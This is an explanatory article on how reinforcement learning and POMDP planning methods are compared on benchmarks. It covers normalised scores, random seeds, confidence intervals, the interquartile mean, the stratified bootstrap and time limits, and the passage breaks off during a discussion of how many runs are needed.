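# Fair comparison of learned and synthesised policies: normalised scores, random seeds, confidence intervals and time limits

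## What a benchmark comparison reports

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Planning under uncertainty deals with much the same problem, but the planner computes how to act from an explicit model of the task, which gives the probability of every outcome of every action. Researchers in both fields test new methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks such as crossing a maze or scheduling traffic on a network. They publish a table with one score per method and task, and consider the method with the best scores to be the better one.

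The conclusions a benchmark table supports depend on what the experimenters divided the scores by, how many times they ran each method, what the ± sign means, and how much time they gave each method. These choices are easy to miss when reading the table, and researchers disagree about how to make and report each one.

### Policies, returns and runs

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what an agent has observed so far, "agent" being the usual word for whatever does the acting, say a simulated robot. Agents mostly act in episodes, which have a start and an end: the robot leaves its first cell, the robot reaches the exit. The return is the total reward from one episode. Many tasks count later rewards for less, so that an episode of $T$ steps has the return

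$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain sum. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a long guide to running experiments, use a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, nothing elsewhere, and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that needs 17 steps gets a return of about 0.84, and an agent that wanders for 200 steps gets 0.13.

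Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy can earn 0.84 in one episode and 0.79 in the next. A policy's value is its expected return, the average it would earn over infinitely many episodes.

A run is one independent execution of a method on one task, from initialisation to final policy. The seed is the number that initialises a run's random number generator, and "averaged over 10 seeds" normally means averaged over ten runs. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and the outcome of one run to a single rat. Some rats are quick and some are lazy, so watching one animal in one maze is not enough to describe the subspecies.

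Each run has to be reduced to a single number, which can be done in more than one way. Patterson and colleagues average the return over the whole of learning, including failures, as do Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One run in the maze scores 0.827 by this measure, although the agent earns between 0.84 and 0.86 per episode by the end of learning. Planning papers usually score only the final policy, since a solver collects no reward while it computes.

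### Simulated values and exact values

A learned policy is typically a neural network. If the task requires memory, the network carries a list of real numbers from step to step, and this list can take infinitely many values. Calculating the value of such a policy is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it by running the policy and averaging the returns. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of each network from 512 simulated episodes. Its tasks are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which have a finite set of states, actions with known probabilities of leading from state to state, and rewards. The agent does not see the state, only an observation that may fit several states.

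A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory states, or nodes. For each node and observation, one lookup table gives the action to take (or the probability of each action) and another gives the next node. Small controllers can perform well. AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) opens with an example in which a robot must get around a rock without knowing where it is, and a two-node controller solves the task almost optimally.

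Put a controller into a POMDP and no choices remain. What is left is a Markov chain, a process that jumps between pairs of (task state, memory node) with known probabilities. Each pair $s$ then has a value that satisfies

$$V(s) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s)\, V(s'),$$

the reward now plus the average value of wherever the process goes next. There is one equation and one unknown per pair, so a computer can solve the system, and the value of the controller is the solution at the starting pair. Take a robot one cell from the exit. Each attempt to leave costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot stays put. Then $V = -1 + 0.2V$, which gives $V = -1.25$. Simulation would give something near −1.25, and a slightly different figure each time.

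The −1.25 is exact only for the model, so it is wrong if the real door sticks more often than the model assumes. Converting a learned policy into this form can also lower its performance. Hudák and colleagues train a network by reinforcement learning and then extract a small controller that imitates it. On a drone task scored by the probability of success, the networks reached 0.61 in simulation, while the extracted controllers, which are slightly different policies, reached 0.58 by exact calculation.

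A synthesised policy is one that a solver computes from a known model, and in this literature it is usually a finite-state controller.

### Why two runs of the same method differ

Training is the best-known source of variation. Patterson and colleagues divide this variation into nature, the network's random initial weights, and nurture, the stream of experience it learns from, which depends on chance and on its own earlier actions. Some solvers also start from random parameters and improve them, so two runs end at different controllers, even though each controller has an exact value. Other solvers, such as the POMDP solver SAYNT, are deterministic, so Hudák and colleagues ran SAYNT once per task and compared its result with the middle range of ten training runs.

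Estimating a value by simulation adds further noise from the test episodes. On a task that Hudák and colleagues call evade-n17, the networks succeed about 85% of the time. With 512 episodes, chance alone would typically shift such an estimate by 0.016 in either direction. The middle half of the ten networks' scores spans 0.02 in the published table, which is about what chance would produce if all ten were equally good. Running more test episodes reduces this noise in each score, but adding training runs does not.

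Sometimes the task changes between runs because the researchers draw problem instances at random, such as a new maze or a new set of obstacles. The differences between runs then show how a method would fare on another draw, which repeated training on one instance cannot show.

Hardware also affects results, even with the seed fixed. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained networks to pick Taiwanese shares and repeated one seed five times. The five results spanned 390 percentage points of excess return over a test period in which buying and holding all the shares earned 240%. Such differences arise partly because computers round, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of adding them, and a graphics processor (GPU) working in parallel does not always use the same order. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*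 (2018) isolated this effect with identical starting networks, identical exploration seeds and a deterministic environment. The runs stayed close together early in training, and then the small errors compounded. Hardware also matters when there is a time limit, because a faster processor does more computation in the same hour.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose five runs of a method score 60, 72, 75, 81 and 112. The mean is 80. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs lie from it:

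$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i - \bar M)^2}.$$

The deviations are −20, −8, −5, 1 and 32. Their squares add up to 1,514; dividing by 4 gives 378.5, and the square root is 19.5. (The divisor is $n-1$ because the mean comes from the same five numbers, which makes the deviations a little too small.)

The standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, measures how far the mean of five runs is likely to fall from the mean of infinitely many. Here it is $19.5/\sqrt{5}$, or 8.7. With twenty runs of the same spread, the standard deviation would still be about 19.5, but the standard error would fall to 4.4. For this reason, Tanaka and Mahmood object to reading the standard error as the variation between runs.

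A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For a 95% interval, the usual recipe is

$$\bar M \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and makes up for the fact that a few runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Patterson and colleagues list 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand. For five runs it is 2.776, so the interval is 80 ± 24, or about 56 to 104.

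If someone repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the true mean. This does not mean that 95% of runs score between 56 and 104, and the run that scored 112 lies outside that range. The share of intervals that actually contain the true value is called the coverage, and it can fall below 95%.

A paper can report the same five runs as 80 ± 19.5, 80 ± 8.7 or 80 ± 24, and a reader who does not know which convention it uses cannot tell a noisy method from a steady one. The standard error, 8.7 here, gives the shortest bar. With five runs and normally distributed scores, the range within one standard error of the sample mean contains the true mean about 63% of the time.

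The bell-curve condition also matters for the t-interval. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, on a small navigation task where about one run in twenty fails badly. Ten runs then have a 60% chance of containing no failure, which makes the estimated mean too high and the estimated spread too small. Their default is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs many times instead of assuming a shape for the distribution, but it cannot account for failures missing from those runs. In that example, about twenty runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals.

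### A results table from planning under uncertainty

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) synthesises controllers that have to work across many models. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different probabilities and rewards. One of them is the true model, but it is not known which. The paper therefore scores a controller by its robust performance, which is its value in the worst model of the set. In the paper's small example, an obstacle can stand in any of three places, and each collision carries a penalty of 100. A controller built for one place does well there but hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the others. The robust controller's worst case amounts to a 2% chance of one collision.

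Their own method, RFPG, alternates between two steps. It uses a verification tool to find the model in which the current controller does worst, without checking the models one by one, and then adjusts the controller's probabilities to do better in that model. When time runs out, it returns the best controller it has found.

The paper compares RFPG with four baselines, each of which pairs one of two existing solvers with one of two ways of handling a set of models. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) presents the first solver, SAYNT. It searches through beliefs (probability distributions over the states the agent might be in) and through small controllers, and each search uses the other's results. On a test model where the aim is to reach a target in as few steps as possible, the belief search alone found a controller that needs 18,870 steps on average, and the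 controller search alone found one that needs 8,223. Together they found an optimal controller, which needs 4,805. The second solver, GA, is plain gradient ascent on the controller's probabilities.

- **Enumeration (SAYNT-E, GA-E):** solve each model separately, then keep the controller with the best worst case.
- **Union (SAYNT-U, GA-U):** merge the models into one large POMDP in which chance picks a model at the start, each with equal probability, and solve that.

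The baselines could not process the complete sets, which contain up to 131,000 models, so Galesloot and colleagues gave all four baselines a random subset of ten models. They ran RFPG on both the full set and the same subset, and labelled the subset version RFPG-S. They then calculated the worst case of each of the six resulting controllers over the full set, so the baselines and RFPG-S were tested mostly on models that were not used to construct them.

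Every method had a one-hour time limit. If a method had not produced a controller by then, the paper instead reports the robust performance of a uniform random policy, which picks each available action with equal probability.

The experiment ran ten times, and "seed" has an unusual meaning here because each repetition of GA-U and SAYNT uses a different subset of ten models. Stratified sampling spreads each subset across the different kinds of model in the full set. Repetitions of GA-U therefore differ in both the subset and the random starting parameters, while repetitions of SAYNT, which is deterministic, differ only in the subset. RFPG proper uses the full set every time.

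Finally, the paper divides every score by RFPG's score, so RFPG is 1.00 in every row and numbers below 1 mean worse than RFPG. The results below are for three of the six benchmarks on the full set, given as mean ± standard error over the ten repetitions. The paper gives no standard error for SAYNT-E here.

| Benchmark | Models in the set | SAYNT-E | SAYNT-U | GA-E | GA-U | RFPG-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
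| Obstacles(8,5) | 12,000 | 0.62 | 0.72 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.18 | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 1.10 ± 0.43 | 1.23 ± 0.39 |
| DPM | 131,000 | 0.54 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |

In Obstacles(8,5), an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with five obstacles in unknown places. In Avoid, it crosses a 5-by-5 grid with patrolling adversaries whose starting points and behaviour are unknown. In DPM, a power manager for an electronic component has to serve as many requests as it can before the battery runs out.

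In one repetition of Obstacles(8,5), RFPG scored −205.9 on the full set, RFPG-S −220.4 and GA-U −230.2. The values are negative because the task is scored in penalties. Dividing GA-U's value by RFPG's would give 1.12 and make the worse controller look better, so the ratio is inverted for penalties. GA-U's normalised score is then 205.9/230.2, or 0.89, in this repetition, compared with an average of 0.81 over all ten.

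A score of 1.00 is whatever RFPG achieved in an hour on one machine, which is not a constant. When Hudák and colleagues ran RFPG ten times on Avoid, also for one hour but on a different computer, the middle half of the runs averaged −174 and the best run reached −140. Multiplying the standard error of the 0.81 score by the t-value for ten runs gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.90, if the t-interval suits these data. The same calculation gives 0.13 to 2.07 for the 1.10 on Avoid. A two-hour limit might also have changed the scores, because RFPG and SAYNT keep looking for better controllers for as long as they run, and a baseline that needed 61 minutes went into the average as a random policy.

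## First view: a few runs suffice if they are pooled and given an interval

The best-known statement of this view is *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), in which Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues start from the computing time that runs require. Most papers in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) use 3 to 10 runs per task. The field's best-known benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, is a collection of more than 50 Atari 2600 video games. Five runs per game at its standard training length take more than 1,000 days on one GPU, so a hundred runs per game would take about 55 years. Agarwal and colleagues do not expect faster hardware to help, because researchers keep moving to harder tasks.

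Supporters of this view accept the small number of runs but want researchers to analyse the scores differently. A paper should pool the runs from all tasks, summarise them with a statistic that a few outliers cannot change much, and publish an interval showing how much the summary might vary with new runs.

In their view, fixing the random seeds can make a result repeatable but does not show how the method would do with other seeds, and a given set of seeds may happen to suit one algorithm. They also advise against significance tests, which sort results into "significant" and "not significant". With enough runs even a trivial gain becomes significant, and readers often take "not significant" to mean there was no gain.

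### A table of normalised runs

Suppose a researcher runs a method $N$ times on each of $M$ tasks. Raw scores from different games are on different scales, so Agarwal and colleagues first rescale each one. For Atari the usual formula is

$$x_{m,n} = \frac{\text{score of run } n \text{ on game } m - \text{random policy's score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random policy's score}},$$

which gives 0 to a policy that presses buttons at random and 1 to an average human player. Here is an invented table with three tasks and four runs on each:

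| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Task mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 1.45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

When Agarwal and colleagues wrote their paper, most papers reported the mean or median of scores like those in the last column. Here the mean is 0.58, and more than half of it comes from one run that scored 4.0. The other eleven runs average 0.27.

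The median is 0.25, the score on task A. It would still be 0.25 if every run on task C had scored zero, or if every run on task B had scored 100. On a large benchmark, a method can score zero on almost half the tasks without lowering its median.

### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) ignores which task a score came from. It sorts all $MN$ scores from lowest to highest, drops the bottom quarter and the top quarter, and averages the rest. If $z_{(1)} \le z_{(2)} \le \dots \le z_{(MN)}$ are the sorted scores and $MN$ is divisible by four,

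$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{MN}\sum_{i=MN/4+1}^{3MN/4} z_{(i)}.$$

The twelve sorted scores in the example are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 4.0. A quarter of twelve is three, so 0, 0 and 0.1 go from the bottom and 0.6, 0.7 and 4.0 go from the top. That leaves

$$\frac{0.1+0.1+0.2+0.3+0.4+0.5}{6} = \frac{1.6}{6} \approx 0.27.$$

Three of task B's four runs have gone, including two quite ordinary ones, and so have both of task C's zeros. (Three runs tie at 0.1, one on A and two on C, and it makes no difference which of them goes.)

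The interquartile mean (IQM) is a 25% trimmed mean. The ordinary mean trims nothing, and the median trims everything but the middle. Heavier trimming protects better against outliers but discards more data, so the result varies more from one experiment to the next. Agarwal and colleagues chose 25% as a compromise. Unlike the median, the IQM falls sharply when a method scores zero on nearly half of the tasks.

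### The stratified bootstrap

The 0.27 comes from only four runs per task, and another four would have given another number. The stratified bootstrap estimates how different it might be by treating the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that could have happened:

1. For each task separately, draw $N$ runs at random from the $N$ observed runs. Put each run back after drawing it, so the same run can come up more than once.
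2. Compute the summary, here the IQM, on the redrawn table.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results as the 95% interval.

"Stratified" refers to the separate drawing in the first step. Raffin's visual guide *Rliable* explains that without separate drawing, some redrawn tables would leave out whole tasks.

One redraw of the example might give (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1) on task A, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7) on B and (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0) on C, with a mean of 0.28 and an IQM of 0.25. Another might give (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4), (4.0, 0.5, 4.0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), with a mean of 0.87 and an IQM of 0.28. The mean depends on how often the 4.0 appears, and it is absent from about a third of redraws. Over all possible redraws, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.27 to 1.15.

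Every redraw keeps the same tasks, so the interval describes what new runs on those tasks might give, but not results on a fourth task. For a deterministic solver such as SAYNT, the interval has zero width, so all the uncertainty in a comparison comes from the learned method.

### Score distributions, the optimality gap and the probability of improvement

A single number hides whether a method is mediocre everywhere or brilliant on some tasks and useless on others. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the score distribution, a curve that gives the share of runs scoring above each level $\tau$:

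$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the curve is at 83% for $\tau = 0$, 50% for $\tau = 0.25$, 25% for $\tau = 0.5$ and 8% for $\tau = 1$. The value of $\tau$ where it crosses 50% is the median over all runs, and when no score is negative, the area under it equals the mean. The same bootstrap gives an uncertainty band around the curve. Agarwal and colleagues call these curves performance profiles, after the curves Dolan and Moré used to compare the solving times of optimisation software.

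An older kind of plot used each task's average score instead of its individual runs. In the example, it would show a third of the tasks above human level because task B averages 1.45, although only one run in twelve scored above human level. A single run can shift the score distribution by at most $1/MN$ at any score.

A method whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better by any sensible summary. On benchmarks with many tasks the curves usually cross, so researchers still need a single number to compare methods. Besides the IQM, Agarwal and colleagues propose two that measure different things.

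The optimality gap measures how far a method falls short of a target $\gamma$, normally 1.0:

$$\text{OG} = \gamma - \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n}\min(x_{m,n}, \gamma).$$

A run above the target counts as exactly reaching it. In the example, the score of 4.0 becomes 1.0, the twelve scores then add up to 4.0, and the gap is $1 - 4/12 = 0.67$. A smaller gap is better. Ignoring gains beyond the target is reasonable if the aim is human-level play, and less so if the aim is to play as well as possible.

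The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen task. With $N$ runs of X and $K$ runs of Y on each task,

$$P(X>Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S(x_{m,i}, y_{m,j}),$$

where $S$ is 1 if X's run scored higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. This is the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard way of comparing two samples, averaged over tasks.

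Let X be the method in the example, and let Y have the same scores on tasks A and C but 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 on task B. On B, X's run of 4.0 beats all four of Y's runs and X's other runs beat none, so X wins 4 of 16 pairs, or 0.25. Identical scores give 0.5 on each of the other two tasks, so the average over the three tasks is 0.42.

| Summary | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.38 | X |
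| Median of task means | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| IQM | 0.27 | 0.32 | Y |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.62 | Y |
| Probability that X beats Y | 0.42 | | Y |

Which method is better depends on whether the 4.0 was luck or a sign of what X can do, and four runs are too few to tell. The probability of improvement also does not measure the size of a win, so a method that is 1% better on every run of every task gets the same score as one that is twice as good.

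### The Atari 100k study

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to find out how much harm using only a few runs does in practice, so they needed a benchmark that takes little enough compute to run many times. They chose Atari 100k, which uses 26 Atari games and limits a learner to 100,000 steps in each, or two to three hours of play. Published results on it mostly came from 3 or 5 runs per game, occasionally from 10 or 20.

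They tested five algorithms. DER and OTR are versions of an older algorithm, Rainbow, adapted to learn from little data, while CURL, DrQ and SPR add ways of learning more from each screen image. They trained each algorithm 100 times on every game, 13,000 training runs in all, and scored each run by its average return over 100 test episodes after training. They then imitated smaller studies by repeatedly drawing between 3 and 100 of these runs and computing the median score.

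The medians varied widely from draw to draw. In *RLiable*, written for general readers, Agarwal and Castro (2021) add that the published medians for CURL, SPR and DrQ were higher than the same algorithms would get on average, while DER's was lower. The published figures put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better.

Sample medians were also biased, meaning that they were wrong on average. Suppose one task always scores 0.2, another always scores 0.6, and a third scores 0 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. The third task's true mean is 0.3, which is also the true median across the three tasks. A researcher who runs each task once gets a median of 0.2 nine times out of ten and 0.6 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.24. In the Atari data, the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. SPR's expected median changed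 by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, more than a third of its 0.08 improvement over one version of DrQ. A comparison between SPR on 5 runs and a rival on 100 could therefore be off by 0.03 because of the run counts alone.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the median on Atari 100k needs nearer to 50 or 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough. They also tested this by comparing two sets of SPR runs after raising every score in one set by a fixed percentage. With the median, it took 25 runs to establish a 25% gain and 100 runs to establish a 10% gain. Even with no gain added, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%, which makes the 100-run figure for a 10% gain look optimistic. The same gains took far fewer runs to establish with the IQM, which is the main practical argument for using it.

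The study also found a problem that no interval can fix. Most papers scored a run by its performance at the end of training, but some, including those for CURL and another algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best score reached during training or across several runs. Taking the best score favours agents whose scores are noisier. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.30 and each evaluation is off by about 0.05 in either direction. The final evaluation averages 0.30, while the best of ten averages about 0.38. For an equally good agent with twice the noise, the best of ten averages about 0.45.

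When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, DER scored far above the results reported for CURL. CURL had the higher median in the original papers, but under the same protocol the evidence strongly favoured DER. Much of SUNRISE's apparent lead over DER also came from how they were scored. Any comparison that copies a rival method's score from its paper risks this error.

### Do the intervals contain the true score?

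A 95% interval is only useful if its coverage is close to 95%. Bootstrapping one task with very few runs falls far short of that. With three runs, one redraw in 27 consists of the lowest run three times over. That is 3.7% of redraws, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If scores are symmetric around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval misses it that often and its coverage is 75%.

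Pooling tasks makes the overall score more precise because errors on different games partly cancel. To measure this effect, Agarwal and colleagues gathered 200 runs, drew small sets from them, computed an interval from each set, and counted how often it contained the score of the whole pool. With about 10 or more runs per game, the percentile intervals contained that score close to 95% of the time, for both the median and the IQM. With 3 runs, the intervals were too narrow. In the slides for their conference talk, *Deep RL at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), though, they describe pooled intervals as reasonably accurate from 5 runs.

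Pooling does not remove all of the error in the interval. The bootstrap measures spread around the sample's own mean, so with $N$ runs per task its estimate of the spread is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$, which is 0.82 for three runs and 0.95 for ten. The ordinary standard deviation corrects for this by dividing by $N-1$, but the bootstrap does not. For a plain mean over many tasks, this alone lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 89% with 3 runs, 92% with 5 and 94% with 10.

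So the case for "3 to 10 runs" is sound near 10 runs and weak near 3. An interval from 3 runs per game is still much better than none, but readers should treat it as somewhat too narrow. The test also covers only one benchmark, and *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan et al., 2024) disputes its conclusion, arguing that a reliable ranking can take hundreds to thousands of runs per task.

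### Older results with intervals added

Agarwal and colleagues then applied their tools to results that the field regarded as settled. On the full Atari benchmark, where each run lasts 200 million frames, M-IQN's reported median was higher than that of Dopamine Rainbow, a widely used implementation of Rainbow, but the two intervals overlap heavily. C51 had a reputation as a clear improvement on DQN, but its interval and score distribution overlap with those of a DQN trained with a newer optimiser. DreamerV2, which learns a model of each game and trains its policy on play simulated by that model, had a very wide interval.

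The ranking of the algorithms also changed between the median, the IQM and the optimality gap. The score distributions explain some of these changes. IQN, another descendant of DQN, has a larger share of runs than Rainbow above every level from twice human performance upwards, but a smaller share above lower levels. IQN is therefore the better choice for very high scores and Rainbow for reaching human level, which the median cannot show.

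The second benchmark was the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. Papers at the time compared algorithms on six of its tasks after 100,000 and 500,000 steps, and claimed progress when the mean scores went up. When confidence intervals were added, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported gains came from chance.

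That conclusion relies on overlapping intervals, which can hide real differences. If two intervals have the same half-width $h$, they stop overlapping when the estimates are $2h$ apart, but a difference of about $1.4h$ is already significant at the 5% level. Two intervals can therefore overlap by more than a quarter of their length even when the difference is significant. The overlaps on the Control Suite were large, so the general finding probably stands, but a small overlap should not count against a method. The probability of improvement avoids this problem by comparing the two methods directly.

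They used that measure on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that tests whether an agent copes with levels it has not seen. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, an algorithm it was supposed to improve on, and several other published improvements had a 50–70% chance of being one. (The usual Procgen scores, divided by those of the algorithm PPO, had problems of their own, because a few games dominated the mean.)

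### Does the IQM discard the hardest tasks?

Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that on Atari 100k, trimming, which is meant to remove flukes, removes entire games. Scores there differ much more between games than between runs of one game. The average score of four agents was 6.35 on Boxing and 0.014 on Seaquest, a difference too large for an unlucky seed to explain. In the individual results, with five runs per game, almost all the runs of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull were in the top quarter, and almost all those of Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway were in the bottom quarter.

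Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, and the IQM drops the lowest 32 and the highest 32, each about six games' worth. If a researcher improves an agent's Seaquest scores but they stay in the bottom quarter, the IQM doesn't change, so the researcher has little reason to try.

In the invented table from earlier, the IQM also stays at 0.27 if the two zeros on task C rise to 0.1.

Users of the IQM want to drop the games at the top. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it on Atari 100k on the grounds that Breakout, Boxing and Krull are easy for learning agents and would inflate a mean. But symmetric trimming also drops games at the bottom, where the unsolved games are.

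Agarwal and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and argued that no single summary is enough. The optimality gap counts every run below the target, however low, and in the example it falls from 0.67 to 0.65 when task C improves. They also describe difficulty progress (DP-25), the mean of the bottom quarter of all runs, which here rises from 0.03 to 0.10. The problem was already visible in their own results on the full Atari benchmark, where the ranking by optimality gap differed from the ranking by IQM because newer algorithms had gained on average while seeming to do worse on games where they were still below human level.

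Lim and colleagues object that these measures can hide weak results on hard games. DIAMOND, an agent that practises inside a learned simulation of each game's screen images, led on almost all of the recommended measures and had the highest mean, at 1.46 times the human level. Yet on the 13 games that were hardest for earlier agents, it did worse than every baseline in their comparison, and its average was 21 times lower than on the other 13. They add that the optimality gap doesn't measure progress beyond human level, and that plots of score distributions usually scale the axis to fit the highest scores, which squeezes the low ones into a small part of the plot.

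They propose a replacement, Sym-HNS, which is the harmonic mean of an agent's average score on the 13 harder games, $\mu_H$, and on the 13 easier ones, $\mu_E$:

$$\text{Sym-HNS} = \frac{2\,\mu_H\,\mu_E}{\mu_H+\mu_E}.$$

Suppose one agent scores 0.1 on a hard task and 11 on an easy one, and a rival scores 0.2 and 10. The first agent has the higher arithmetic mean (5.55 against 5.1), but the rival has the higher harmonic mean (0.39 against 0.20) because it scores twice as high on the hard task and only 9% lower on the easy one.

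The disagreement is about whether to measure gains as differences or as ratios. If an agent's score on Seaquest rises from 0.014 to 0.028, the score has doubled, but the agent is still playing at 3% of human level, and the optimality gap over 26 games shrinks by 0.0005. That gain is negligible to someone who wants agents that play well, but not to someone looking for the first signs of progress on an unsolved problem.

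Sym-HNS has weak points too. It splits games into harder and easier ones by whether four particular agents averaged below or above 75% of human level, so other agents could have produced a different split. Lim and colleagues also introduced the measure together with their own agent, JEDI, which leads on Sym-HNS but, at 1.36, trails DIAMOND on the ordinary mean. They are right about what the trimming does, though, so an IQM on Atari 100k needs a second measure that covers the lowest-scoring games. DP-25 or a list of scores per game would do, and neither depends on a choice of reference agents.

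Trimming causes a different problem on a single task. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment they tried. In a small world with a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off it immediately, every time. Dropping the worst quarter of the runs hides those agents. Patterson and colleagues recommend the IQM mainly for collections of environments.

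### How far the practice has spread

The method is easy to adopt because existing software implements it. Google Research's *rliable*, the free Python library that came with the 2021 paper, computes the intervals, curves and summaries described above. Raffin reports that RL Baselines3 Zoo, a popular framework for training agents, supports it. Another library, evaluma, has its own version for comparing models across datasets and uses 1,000 redraws by default.

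In June 2026, Tanaka and Mahmood described the bootstrapped interval around the IQM as one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field.

Some papers follow the recipe closely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests Atari agents on slightly altered versions of their games and uses the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals as its main measure. It first averages over the altered versions of each game so that games with more versions do not get more weight. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) reports both the IQM and score distributions, and relies more on the distributions to compare methods.

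Other papers use the same terms but change the procedure. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the IQM to the seeds of one task and recomputes it at every point of the learning curve. A run trimmed early in training may return to the average later, so the curve does not follow a fixed group of runs. With five seeds, it would average three at each point. Patterson and colleagues warn about this single-task use, which loses the pooling across tasks that made the intervals trustworthy.

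*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) cites the advice to report intervals but computes them as the mean ± 1.96 standard errors. If scores are normally distributed, such an interval contains the true mean about 88% of the time with five runs and about 81% with three. A t-interval would raise both figures to 95% without extra runs.

*CRAX* (2026), a fast benchmark for agents that must learn while respecting safety limits, draws a different lesson from Agarwal and colleagues. Its developers ran 20 seeds on each of eight environments to see how many they needed. With 3 seeds, the 95% bands overlapped for most of training and the order of the methods was unclear. They used 10 seeds for their main results, which left an interval of about ±5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. They also noticed that with few seeds the results on a task can look settled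 when they are not, and that the interval does not show this.

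## Second view: the number of runs must follow from the difference claimed

The first view is about how best to analyse the few runs that researchers can manage. On the second view, anyone who wants to show that one method beats another should first decide how large a difference would matter, then work out how many runs it takes to detect it, and do that many.

Patterson and colleagues argue that a small computing budget does not justify doing fewer runs, just as a laboratory that can afford only one rat may not run the experiment on one rat and has to do different research. They consider five runs too few for a strong claim in almost every case, and even thirty can be too few when a method sometimes fails badly. A group without the computing budget for enough runs on Atari should pick a smaller task, ideally one built to test a specific claim about the algorithm.

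### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

The best-known evidence for this view is a small experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). They trained TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The t value is the difference between the group means divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same.

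Both groups used the same setup, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead badly, but not how often they do. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance alone.

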